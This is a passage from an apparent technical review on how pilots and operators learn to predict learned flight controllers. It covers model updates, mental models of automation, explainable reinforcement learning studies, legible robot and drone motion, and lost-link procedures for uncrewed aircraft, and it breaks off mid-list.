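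Suppose a certain pull on the stick normally raises the nose at 4 degrees per second, but a failure halves the response to 2. The pilot pulls twice as hard and gets 4 degrees per second again. If the controller meanwhile restores the normal response, the harder pull that was right a few seconds earlier now raises the nose at 8 degrees per second, twice the rate the pilot wants.

These studies measured flying errors, stick movements and pilots' ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting. They also don't show that fixed weights would have been better. After a failure, a fixed controller leaves the pilot to learn how the damaged aircraft responds, while an adaptive one may restore the response the pilot already knows. The danger is greatest while the controller is still adapting, especially if the pilot can't tell whether it has finished.

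### How updates undo what pilots have learned

If a system is not allowed to learn in flight, it changes when the manufacturer installs a new version instead. Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that people who work with an AI system learn when it is likely to be wrong. An update can make the system more accurate but introduce errors in situations where people have learned to rely on it. In their experiments, some updates improved the AI but made the people and the AI perform worse together.

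Suppose an AI adviser judges whether a landing is safe. In 1,000 cases it is wrong 100 times, always in heavy rain. The crews have learned this, so they check its advice in rain and catch every error. A new version corrects 60 of those errors but makes 30 new ones in dry crosswinds, where the crews don't check.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 900 | 930 |
| Errors in heavy rain, which crews catch | 100 | 40 |
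| Errors in dry crosswinds, which crews miss | 0 | 30 |

The adviser's accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent, but the number of errors the crews miss rises from 0 to 30. Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here the score is 870 out of 900, or about 97 percent. An update can therefore score high and still create a serious problem if the new errors occur where people have stopped checking.

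Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates in tests on data about criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. Compatibility improved when training included a penalty for errors in cases that the old version had got right, though developers may have to give up some accuracy.

Learned controllers are especially prone to this problem because retraining can change all the weights, whereas an engineer can often correct one rule in conventional software without changing the others. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights led to a vastly different final model. EASA's September 2026 paper also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates.

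A new version that passes safety checks may still not fly as pilots expect. A manufacturer could run the old and new versions through the same 10,000 simulated approaches, find where their flight paths differ by more than pilots can tolerate, and train pilots on those cases. It could also reject an update if the performance gain is too small to justify retraining. Airlines already train pilots on the differences between variants of an aircraft.

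### What an accurate forecast requires

Pilots never know the exact state of the aircraft and its controller, which limits what they can forecast. Suppose the display rounds airspeed to the nearest knot, so 139.8 and 140.2 both appear as 140. If ten seconds later the first aircraft is at 130 knots and the second at 145, no single forecast can be within 5 knots of both. The same problem arises if the difference is in the controller's memory or its random numbers. For the aircraft to be predictable, differences the pilot can't see must therefore have only small effects on it, at least over the period the pilot has to forecast and in most of the conditions where the forecast matters.

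A system can be predictable to a pilot without being strictly deterministic, because small random variations do no harm if they stay within the pilot's tolerance. In principle, it could also be predictable without fixed weights, if the controller adapted quickly enough to keep the aircraft's response familiar. But fixing the weights is the most practical way to keep the pilot's knowledge valid, because engineers don't yet have an accepted method for showing that a controller will keep learning safely.

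A pilot may be unable to predict what a controller will do even if it has fixed weights, determinism and low sensitivity. Such a controller might adjust its approach speed for the aircraft's weight, the temperature, the wind and the slope of the runway. Each adjustment is only a few knots, but on some days they add up, and a pilot who expects 137 knots sees 145. The controller has done what it did in every test under those conditions. The pilot was wrong because nobody had taught them how the adjustments combine, and they had not flown with the controller enough to find out.

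## How operators form expectations of a controller without discrete modes

A controller that adjusts its approach speed for weight, temperature, wind and runway slope gives the pilot a lot to learn. Even if each factor had only three levels, there would be 81 combinations. But pilots of conventional aircraft don't know everything about their autopilot either. They work with a simplified mental model of it, which is usually enough.

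*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) presents a method for checking whether a pilot's simplified model of the automation is good enough. The method is for automation with modes, so it also shows what a pilot loses without them.

### When a simpler model is good enough

Degani and Heymann describe the automation as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. Some events come from the pilot, such as turning a knob, and others happen by themselves, such as reaching an altitude. The pilot's model of the automation is a second, smaller state machine, which they call the user model. It can leave out many internal details, but it must let the pilot distinguish the states that matter for the task.

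A hypothetical autopilot has five states. The pilot needs to know whether the aircraft is level, is climbing and will level off at the set altitude, or is climbing and will not level off.

| State | What the pilot needs to know | What happens if the pilot sets a higher altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, left computer in charge | Will level off | Levels off at the new altitude |
| Climb, right computer in charge | Will level off | Levels off at the new altitude |
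| Capture (easing into level flight) | Will level off | Changes to open climb |
| Level | Is level | Stays level |
| Open climb | Will not level off | Stays in open climb |

The pilot can treat the two climb states as one, because the pilot should expect the same behavior in both and both respond the same way to later events. Merging them gives an adequate user model with four states.

Suppose the training manual also merges capture with climb, because the aircraft is approaching the set altitude in both. This three-state model works until air traffic control clears the aircraft to a higher altitude just as it is leveling off. The pilot sets the new altitude and expects the aircraft to level off there, but it climbs through that altitude. More practice with the three-state model would not help, because the same action can have two different results in what the pilot takes to be the same state.

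Two machine states can share one state in the user model only if the operator should expect the same thing in both, and every event leads from them to states that can also share one. A computer can check this by running the machine and user models side by side and looking for mismatches. The display must also distinguish the states that the user model separates. If it shows the same word for climb and capture, a pilot who knows all four states still can't tell which of the two the aircraft is in.

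The Asiana 214 crew's mental model contained a more basic error. They expected the autothrottle to maintain speed in HOLD, which was wrong even before anyone touched another control.

### What pilots lose without modes

The side-by-side check needs a finite list of states, which a learned controller without modes doesn't have. The pilot can still divide conditions into regions, such as those in which the aircraft will be slower than 137 knots in ten seconds and those in which it won't. A rule of thumb is adequate if the pilot can reliably use it to identify the current region. But no display shows the boundary between regions, which may depend on six readings at once, and engineers can check the rule only on a sample of conditions.

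Operators still form expectations of a controller that has no discrete modes. They guess its goal and assume that it will do whatever serves that goal. They ask what they or a good human pilot would do. They remember a similar case and expect the same result. They also learn where the system tends to fail, which tells them when to watch it closely.

All of these ways of forming expectations can mislead. A controller that starts its descent late may be saving fuel or avoiding traffic below, and a pilot who guesses the wrong goal will expect the wrong next move. An approach the pilot remembers may differ from the current one in a reading the pilot never noticed. The experiments described below tested how well such expectations work, but they used lay people and mostly simple games, so their percentages don't apply to pilots.

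### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to recognize when an AI adviser is wrong. In their online game, shapes moved along an assembly line and an adviser named Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from Marvin, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they pressed a button to get the right answer instead. The researchers decided at random which kinds of shape were defective, so players could earn money only by learning which shapes Marvin got wrong.

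One player faced a Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, the player stopped accepting its answers on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones until learning about those separately. The player began treating all small circles alike only after another mistake on a small red one. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. The player needed dozens of examples to get from a few remembered cases to a very simple rule.

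Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Players earned more when a single condition described Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when the errors could fall under either of two conditions, such as "red and square" or "small and circle". They generally earned less when the shapes had more features.

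The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected how well players chose. In three versions, Marvin made errors only on shapes that met the condition, getting 100, 85 or 70 percent of those shapes wrong. The share of players who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100 percent. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the shapes that met the condition and 15 percent of the others, and the share stayed close to 50 percent.

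The payments may explain part of this difference. In the fourth version, accepting Marvin's answer on a shape outside the condition earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. So players had less to gain from learning the pattern, and they still lost 16 cents whenever they accepted a wrong answer.

Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can also seem random when they depend on something only the machine can detect. For example, a controller might fly badly when two sensors disagree slightly, while the display shows only one of the readings. Showing both could let operators learn when the controller will fail, without changing it. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI errors.

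### Predicting the next action

A pilot who knows where a controller fails may still not know which way it will turn. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested this kind of prediction with 124 people who had not studied AI. An agent trained by reinforcement learning played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted its target and then saw what it did. One group saw only this, while the others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the parts of the reward, or both.

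How well people predicted the agent's choices depended heavily on the situation. On four decisions, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations were right. On others, where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, every group did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. For example, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, or attacked elsewhere when it could have protected a friendly unit. In one such case, 77 percent were wrong. They expected the agent to attack a tank because it was nearly destroyed or because it threatened a friendly unit, which are sensible reasons for a human player.

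People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent's method better at the end than people who saw none. But on three decisions they made the worst predictions of any group, and people who saw no explanations made the best. On one of these decisions, people without explanations could use a simple rule that happened to work, that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. Some people who saw both kinds of explanation tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though they had eight minutes for most decisions.

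No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. Fourteen may be too few to learn from, since the player in Bansal's game needed about 45 rounds to learn a rule about small circles. But the result suggests that seeing what a controller did, even with an accurate display of its reasons, doesn't quickly teach people what it will do next. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behavior no better with saliency maps than with plain screenshots, though results varied widely between situations.

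The 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues had a much better result. Participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. With the researchers' explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as with the alternatives, which included no explanation and two simpler kinds. A rule stated in words is easier to use than a map of influences, and participants could still see it when they made the second prediction. In the strategy game, people saw an explanation only after predicting and had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. A pilot with no time to read would also have to rely on what they had learned from earlier explanations.

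*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people to predict the agent's next action as a general test of explanations. It acknowledges that the explanation then can't include that action. The test therefore wouldn't work for cockpit displays that preview the controller's next action. Evaluators could instead ask pilots to predict the aircraft's speed or position some time after that action.

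### Learning from selected examples

Watching a controller is slow because most of a flight is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, designed a program that picks out the moments most worth watching. It gives each situation *s* an importance score:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The maximum and minimum are over all available actions, and *Q* is the total value from the earlier reward-decomposition example. In that example, continuing the landing was worth −65 and going around was worth −40, so the importance is 25. If two headings in cruise are worth −40 and −41, the importance is 1, and the program would probably leave that moment out. A second version of the program also avoids clips that look alike.

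Participants watched clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose the one they wanted to play for them, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better agent. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The best agent took more risks early on, so the opening clips made it look reckless. In the second experiment, with 48 people, selecting clips that also differed from one another helped further with the hardest comparison.

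Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate how well they chose. In one comparison, they chose better with selected clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Some judged the agent by comparing it with themselves, and one explained a choice by saying, "He went the way I would have."

Amir and Amir studied whether people could choose the better agent, but left prediction of the agents' actions for later work. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) came somewhat closer to testing prediction by asking 133 people about agents' strategies. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One earned the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when ghosts caught it. After watching clips, participants picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, and wrong picks lowered their scores.

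| Clips | Average score without saliency maps | Average score with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Chosen for importance and variety | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Selecting the clips made a clear difference, but adding saliency maps brought no significant gain. The clips helped people identify what the agents were trying to do, while the maps helped them notice that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man. In preliminary trials, the highlighting for some agents was spread over the screen because they had not yet learned what was important. Some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more.

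*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) applies this idea to a task closer to a pilot's. It designs summaries for someone who must decide when to take over from a driving agent and reports promising early results.

### How far knowing the goal helps

A pilot who knows what a controller is trying to achieve can rule out many possible actions, but some explanations don't help people identify the goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to identify which of four goals an agent had. With two methods that focused on the agent's next action, they were right 28.7 and 22.5 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. With the less accurate method, people consistently mistook one goal for another, so a similar display could give a pilot a specific but wrong idea of the controller's goal.

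*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that people judged agents' preferences better when they saw bars showing each part of the reward. Adding selected clips of the agents' behavior didn't improve these judgments further overall, though it seemed to help when an agent's preferences were nearly equal.

An operator who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict many of its actions. In the strategy game, most of the people who explained that the agent was maximising its score had seen the reward bars. But everyone who saw only the reward bars mispredicted one of its decisions to attack an enemy of medium strength. They needed to know how much weight the agent gave to its own health. Similarly, a pilot may know that a controller balances fuel against delay and still not know whether it will slow down for a 5-knot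 headwind.

### Extracting a smaller model from a trained controller

Engineers can try to find a simple user model for the pilot by training a surrogate decision tree to imitate the controller, as described earlier. They can also try extracting a finite-state machine from the controller, which would bring back something like modes.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019) extracted discrete states from game-playing networks with a memory. They forced each network's memory and observations into a limited set of codes, recorded which code followed which, and merged codes that behaved alike. The merging is broadly similar to the way Degani and Heymann simplify an autopilot. For Pong, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough to play perfectly. The states were only codes, so people still had to work out what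 they meant.

A perfect game score also doesn't show that the extracted machine behaves like the original. Suppose a network always passes storms on the left and the tree extracted from it always passes them on the right. Both avoid every storm, so they have the same score, but a pilot who learned the tree would predict every turn wrongly. An accuracy figure for a description has to measure how often the description agrees with the controller that will fly.

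Even high agreement can be inadequate if the errors occur when the aircraft changes behaviour. Suppose engineers divide a three-minute approach into 18 ten-second periods, and the aircraft changes behaviour in two of them. Suppose also that an extracted machine is right in all 16 steady periods but in only 91 percent of the periods with a change. Its overall agreement is (16 + 2 × 0.91) / 18, or about 99 percent. But if errors at the two changes are independent, it gets at least one change wrong on 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent, of approaches.

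A pilot who trusts the description can then make two opposite mistakes. If the extracted machine predicts a descent and the controller levels off to avoid traffic, the pilot may think the controller is faulty and override a correct action. If the extracted machine predicts that the controller will add thrust below 137 knots and on this approach it doesn't, the pilot may wait for thrust that never comes, as the Asiana crew did. Showing the extracted state on a display could make this worse, because it would look like an ordinary mode name, which pilots know to be exact.

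A description that closely matches the controller may be too long to learn. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) turns neural controllers into simpler ones, translates these into a common programming language and estimates how hard they are to follow. It separates the effort of tracing one action from that of reading the whole policy. A deep decision tree may be easy to trace, since each situation uses only one branch, but a pilot must remember the whole tree to anticipate the controller.

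*ReShap* (2026) describes a study with two tasks. In the first, people work out an agent's action from a readable stand-in for its policy, which tests whether they can follow the stand-in. In the second, they watch pairs of clips, one with the original policy and one with a stand-in, and rate how much they trust each. Neither task measures whether the stand-in acts like the original policy. Even equal trust ratings wouldn't show this, because people may trust two agents equally when the agents act differently. Before using a stand-in to train pilots, evaluators would have to compare pilots' forecasts with the original controller's behaviour.

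Other descriptions leave out even more. The 2025 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers work that summarises a policy by its landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach. For an approach, these might be a certain speed ten miles out and alignment with the runway at five miles. Pilots could learn such a list quickly and notice when the aircraft misses a landmark, but they couldn't use it to predict what the aircraft will do between landmarks.

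Summaries also become less reliable when several aircraft interact. In a study with 20 participants, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* found that people answered questions about coordination better with a new summary of the group's behaviour than with an older kind that showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately. Each agent's most likely plan may not fit into the group's most likely plan. For example, two drones may each usually inspect the north side of a site first, but when they fly together, one goes south. A remote pilot who had learned each drone's behaviour separately would expect both to go north.

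### Training controllers to behave in nameable ways

Developers can also build in simplicity from the start by training a separate controller for each phase of flight and displaying the name of the active one. For example, one controller could handle the descent, another could slow the aircraft and a third could line it up with the runway, with a selector switching between them.

If engineers write the selector's rules, the switching is an ordinary state machine, and they can check the pilot's model of it with Degani and Heymann's method. If the selector is also learned, the display still shows what the aircraft is doing now but gives the pilot no basis for expecting the next change. Engineers could reduce this problem by having the selector hold each choice for at least 20 seconds and signal a change five seconds ahead, as long as urgent manoeuvres could override both limits. Engineers would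 still have to test how quickly the "slow down" controller slows the aircraft, and pilots would have to learn it.

These restrictions probably reduce performance somewhat. An unrestricted controller can slow down while descending, whereas one that must descend and slow down separately may need a longer approach and more fuel. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy when a person makes the final decision. Their work is about AI that gives advice rather than AI that controls a system, but the argument seems at least as strong for a pilot who has seconds to take over.

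A less restrictive approach is to keep one network but penalise complexity during training. Bansal and colleagues mention earlier work that trained networks so that a small decision tree could imitate them. Developers choose how heavily to weigh simplicity against performance. The penalty should make an extracted tree more accurate for its size, but it doesn't guarantee that the network matches the tree in conditions outside the training data.

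### Practice in a simulator

Airline pilots already form many of their expectations of the autoflight system by flying with it. A simulator lets them start earlier and make mistakes safely. But ordinary practice rarely includes unusual behaviour. If a controller does something surprising on one approach in 100, a pilot who flies 40 typical approaches has only about a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of seeing it.

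An instructor can choose approaches that include such behaviour, and the clip experiments suggest that well-chosen examples teach more than random ones. But the instructor can't leave the selection entirely to the controller's estimates, because Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent's estimates may not identify the important situations. If the estimates don't reflect the danger of a wet runway, a wet-runway approach would get a low score, and the program would leave out the approach that pilots most need to see. Selected examples can also make rare events seem common, so pilots need to know how often each one happens.

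Pilots should also be able to test their own ideas about the controller. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked people to work out what triggered an agent's behaviour. Four of the five people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips guessed the trigger after two videos, compared with two of the eight who could search for situations themselves. But the searchers who found the right trigger could confirm it, while four of the clip watchers said they had trouble checking their guesses. The study also found signs of confirmation bias, which made people overconfident. With 13 participants these numbers are only suggestive, but a simulator session can easily combine the two methods. The instructor shows a few revealing approaches, the pilots say what they think the controller is responding to, and then they change the wind or the weight to check.

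How much operators learn from practice depends on the controller. Players learned Marvin's errors when they followed a simple, consistent pattern, but made little progress when Marvin also made random errors outside that pattern. More simulator hours would probably do little to help a pilot predict a controller whose behaviour depends on six interacting readings, two of which the pilot can't see.

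Pilots may also memorise the practice approaches without learning anything that applies to new ones. An instructor could check this by keeping some approaches back for a final test. If pilots predict 95 percent of the practised approaches correctly but only 70 percent of the new ones, they have mostly learned individual cases, and 70 percent is the better estimate of how well they will predict in flight.

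## Predictable and legible motion in robots and aircraft

Operators often predict what a controller will do next by guessing its goal. The goal is easier to guess if the machine's movement reveals its destination early. Roboticists call such movement legible. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined legible and predictable motion mathematically and found that the two can conflict.

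Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table together, and the robot reaches for the right-hand cup of two. If its hand moves straight towards the cup, the person can't tell at first which one it will pick up. If the hand swings out to the right first, the person can tell sooner, but the movement is longer and looks odd to someone who already knew which cup it would take.

### Inferring the path and inferring the goal

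In this theory, predictable motion follows the path an observer would expect given the goal. This sense of "predictable" is narrower than general forecast accuracy because it assumes that the observer already knows the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who sees the start of the path infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect efficient movement. Let *ξ* be a path from a start *S* to a goal *G*, and let *C*[*ξ*] be its cost as the observer sees it, such as its length. The path the observer expects, *I*_P(*G*), is the cheapest one:

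*I*_P(*G*) = the path *ξ* from *S* to *G* with the lowest *C*[*ξ*]

Other paths are less predictable the more they cost:

Predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*[*ξ*])

For the opposite inference, let *ξ*_SQ be the part of the path the robot has covered so far, from *S* to its present position *Q*. The observer infers the most probable goal, *I*_L:

*I*_L(*ξ*_SQ) = the goal *G* with the highest *P*(*G* | *ξ*_SQ)

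By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to *P*(*ξ*_SQ | *G*) × *P*(*G*). Here *P*(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved, and *P*(*ξ*_SQ | *G*) is how likely this movement would be if the robot were heading for *G*. An exact calculation has to add up every path the robot might take. Counting only the cheapest ones gives a much simpler formula:

*P*(*G* | *ξ*_SQ) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(*V*_G(*S*) − *V*_G(*Q*))

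*V*_G(*S*) is the lowest cost of reaching *G* from the start, and *V*_G(*Q*) is the lowest cost from the present position. The symbol ∝ means that the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total. A goal therefore becomes more probable as the robot makes more progress towards it than towards the other goals.

### A drone with two landing pads

A drone is about to fly to one of two landing pads. Both are 90 metres ahead, one 30 metres to the left and the other 30 metres to the right. An observer thinks the pads are equally likely and counts one unit of cost for every 10 metres of flight. The drone is going to the right pad and could take any of three paths:

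- straight to the pad
- a bowed path, diagonally to a point 30 metres ahead and 30 metres to the right, then straight ahead
- a wide path, to a point 30 metres ahead and 60 metres to the right, then back in towards the pad

After 42 metres on the bowed path, the drone is 60.0 metres from the right pad and 84.9 metres from the left. Both pads were equally far away at the start, so the odds depend only on the remaining distances. They are exp(8.49 − 6.00), or about 12 to 1, in favour of the right pad, which is a probability of 92 percent.

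| Path to the right pad | Total length | Probability of right pad after 42 m | Predictability compared with straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 94.9 m | 80% | 1 |
| Bowed | 102.4 m | 92% | 0.47 |
| Wide | 134.2 m | 94% | 0.02 |

An observer who knows the destination expects the straight path, while one who doesn't know it learns more from the bowed path, which is 8 percent longer. The wide path is the most legible of the three at this point, but it adds 41 percent to the distance and raises the probability by only two percentage points over the bowed path. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an observer might think the drone is going somewhere else.

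### Testing the theory on people

Dragan and her colleagues tested whether the conflict in the formulas also appears in people's judgements. They recruited lay people online and showed them videos of a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Viewers who didn't know the goal identified it better from curved, legible movements than from direct ones. Those who knew it said the direct movement was closer to what they had expected.

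Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, then studied how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. They limited how much a path could depart from the expected one. More legible paths helped people infer the goal within this limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. The wide path in the drone example would probably have this effect.

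The theory depends on knowing what the observer considers efficient, which Dragan and Srinivasa call a key challenge. For a drone over an empty field, path length may be an adequate measure. A pilot watching an approach also cares about speed, descent rate and a stable flight path, and an air traffic controller may expect traffic to follow the route he or she would have chosen. If engineers misjudge what the observer considers efficient, a path they designed to be legible could suggest the wrong goal.

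### Small drones that show where they are going

Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, tried to make the motion of small flying robots easier for people to interpret by borrowing three techniques from animation. A drone could fly in an arc instead of a straight line, speed up and slow down gradually (easing), or back up briefly before setting off (anticipation), as a cartoon character leans back before running.

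In the first study, 85 people recruited online watched ten-second clips of a virtual drone in a warehouse. They paused each clip as soon as they thought they knew where the drone was going, then chose from four answers. Each person saw ten different manoeuvres, all with the same combination of techniques.

No combination of arcs, easing and anticipation made people significantly more accurate on any single manoeuvre. Easing improved a score that combined speed and accuracy, but anticipation worsened it. Szafir and colleagues think the extra movement in anticipation delayed people's answers. An arc with easing clearly helped when the drone was about to avoid a person.

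Backing up as a signal made the drone's flight about 60 percent longer, because the drone flew backwards for 30 percent of the distance to its target and then had to cover that ground again. The paper reports an increase of only 33 percent, which seems to leave out the return.

In the second study, 24 people in a laboratory watched a real quadcopter scan printed codes around the room, once with the techniques that had scored best in the first study and once without. They believed that a different operator was flying it each time. They preferred the "operator" who used the techniques, found the movement more natural and felt safer. But the study collected ratings and did not test whether people could predict the drone better, so it has the same weakness as asking pilots whether a controller feels predictable.

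Drones can also give signals that don't affect the flight path. In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) put lights on a drone to show its direction. With three of their designs, people predicted the drone's movements faster and more accurately than without a signal. Lights use very little energy and no extra airspace, so they are more practical than exaggerated movement whenever the observer is close enough to see them.

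*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), which concerns ground robots, notes that it is unclear which signaling channel best conveys a given intention, or what people believe when two channels conflict. A drone would create such a conflict if its lights indicated a left turn while its body tilted right.

### A learned planner in the traffic pattern

Many small airports have no control tower, so pilots have to coordinate with one another. They follow a traffic pattern, a standard rectangular route around the runway. *SoRTS* (Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for flying in this pattern among human pilots.

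The planner tries out possible sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. Each move is a combination of airspeed, climb or descent rate and turn, which the aircraft holds for 20 seconds, and there are 252 of them. The planner gives each move *a* in situation *s* a score:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*₁*P*_S(*s*, *a*) + *c*₂*P*_R(*s*, *a*)

*Q* is the average value of the simulated futures that follow the move. *P*_S favours moves that human pilots are likely to make, according to a neural network trained on 111 days of recorded traffic at an airport near Pittsburgh. *P*_R favours moves that keep the aircraft close to a standard route that pilots already know. *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the weights of these two terms.

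Navarro and colleagues recruited 26 pilots, three of them students, with an average of 986 flight hours. In a simulator, each pilot landed three times while a second aircraft was trying to land on the same runway. A human, SoRTS, and a simpler planner that considered only the next move each flew the second aircraft for one landing. After each landing, the pilots rated the other aircraft.

The ratings of SoRTS and the human did not differ detectably for safety (an average of comfort and predictability) or efficiency, but with only 26 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. SoRTS also strayed further from the standard route than the human did. The simpler planner did worse on both ratings, and in one case it crossed over the runway twice while the pilot was landing.

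Pilots who rated an aircraft as more predictable also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.77. Comfort correlated more strongly with trust, at 0.92. But the pilots gave all these ratings after the same flight, so a good general impression could have raised all of them. The pilots also never had to forecast where the other aircraft would go.

SoRTS also assumes perfect information about the other aircraft's intentions and position, which no real aircraft has. When five simulated aircraft all used SoRTS, 16.4 percent failed by coming within 200 metres of another. A pleasant flight beside one other aircraft is therefore weak evidence that the planner is safe in heavier traffic.

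The study suggests that a learned planner can seem predictable to pilots by following the pattern, without exaggerating its movements. A pilot in the pattern already knows that the other aircraft will land and roughly how it will get there, but may not know which aircraft will go first. Legible motion could help, and researchers have already extended the theory beyond destinations. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot's movement showed whether it would pass a person on the left or right. An aircraft could similarly slow early to show that it was giving way, as long as it stayed safely above its stall speed.

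### The cost of exaggeration in larger aircraft

An extra 8 metres hardly matters for a small drone. The same bowed path on a 30-nautical-mile leg would add 2.4 miles and take the aircraft up to 6 miles from the straight line. US controllers usually keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally near an airport and 5 miles elsewhere, unless they are 1,000 feet apart vertically. An airliner that signalled its destination this way would use extra fuel and occupy airspace that other flights need, and the controller would probably think the detour was a mistake.

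Aeroplanes can't back up, and passengers feel every extra turn and change of speed. A sharp early turn may make the destination obvious to someone on the ground but alarm the people on board. Air taxi designers would have to limit these movements even if they helped observers tell where the aircraft was going.

An observer must also be able to see the signal. On a radar display 2,000 pixels wide that covers 60 nautical miles, one pixel represents about 56 metres, so the drone's 30-metre bow would be invisible. If the display updates every five seconds, an aircraft at 150 knots moves almost 400 metres between updates. These displays usually show height as a number, so a controller would see a vertical arc only as changing digits.

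Engineers can account for the observer's viewpoint. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that projects the path and the possible goals onto the plane the observer sees, then calculates legibility there. But one flight may have several observers, such as a pilot on board, a controller and the pilots of nearby aircraft. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* covers planning for several observers, including some with limited visibility. A path that is clear to all of them may be longer than one designed for a single observer.

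*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots in hallways, points out that earlier research on legible motion assumed fully attentive observers. A controller handling a dozen aircraft can't watch the start of every turn. The study also notes that a destination can be hard to define when a robot has to keep adjusting to a crowd. Similarly, an aircraft weaving between storms may have no single intermediate goal for its movement to reveal.

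For the pilot on board, a display is a better source of information than the aircraft's motion because it can show the next turn before the aircraft banks, without using extra fuel or airspace. Motion is more useful to people without such a display, like a ground worker near a delivery drone or the pilot of a small aircraft that receives no data from the drone.

Aviation uses movement as a signal in one unusual situation, when a military pilot intercepts another aircraft. The military pilot rocks the fighter's wings, and the intercepted pilot does the same to acknowledge the signal. This differs from legible motion because both pilots have to learn the code beforehand and could not work out its meaning from the movement alone.

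### How procedures reduce the need for legible motion

Airline flights follow filed plans, published routes and controllers' instructions. In the formula, these raise *P*(*G*), the probability the observer gives to the goal before the aircraft moves. Suppose a message had already made the observer of the two landing pads 99 percent sure of the right pad. After 42 metres, the straight path would raise this to 99.7 percent and the bowed path to 99.9 percent. Exaggerating the path would therefore add 0.2 percentage points to the observer's confidence, compared with 12 without the message.

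Procedures also cover one of the worst communication failures, the loss of the radio link to an uncrewed aircraft. A remote pilot normally commands the aircraft over this link. Without it, neither the pilot nor the air traffic controller can tell the aircraft where to go. Controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way, so they need to know its path in advance. Under the FAA's definition of lost link, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)*, the aircraft then performs "a predictable or planned maneuver".

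Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The link deteriorates. A proposal to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, would have the aircraft wait 30 seconds near an airport, or four minutes elsewhere, before declaring the link lost.
2. The aircraft's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, sends the code 7400.
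3. The aircraft generally continues on its current route for a set time, so that controllers and other pilots can prepare.
4. It follows its lost-link route, which may take it to its destination or another airport, or keep it circling at an agreed point.

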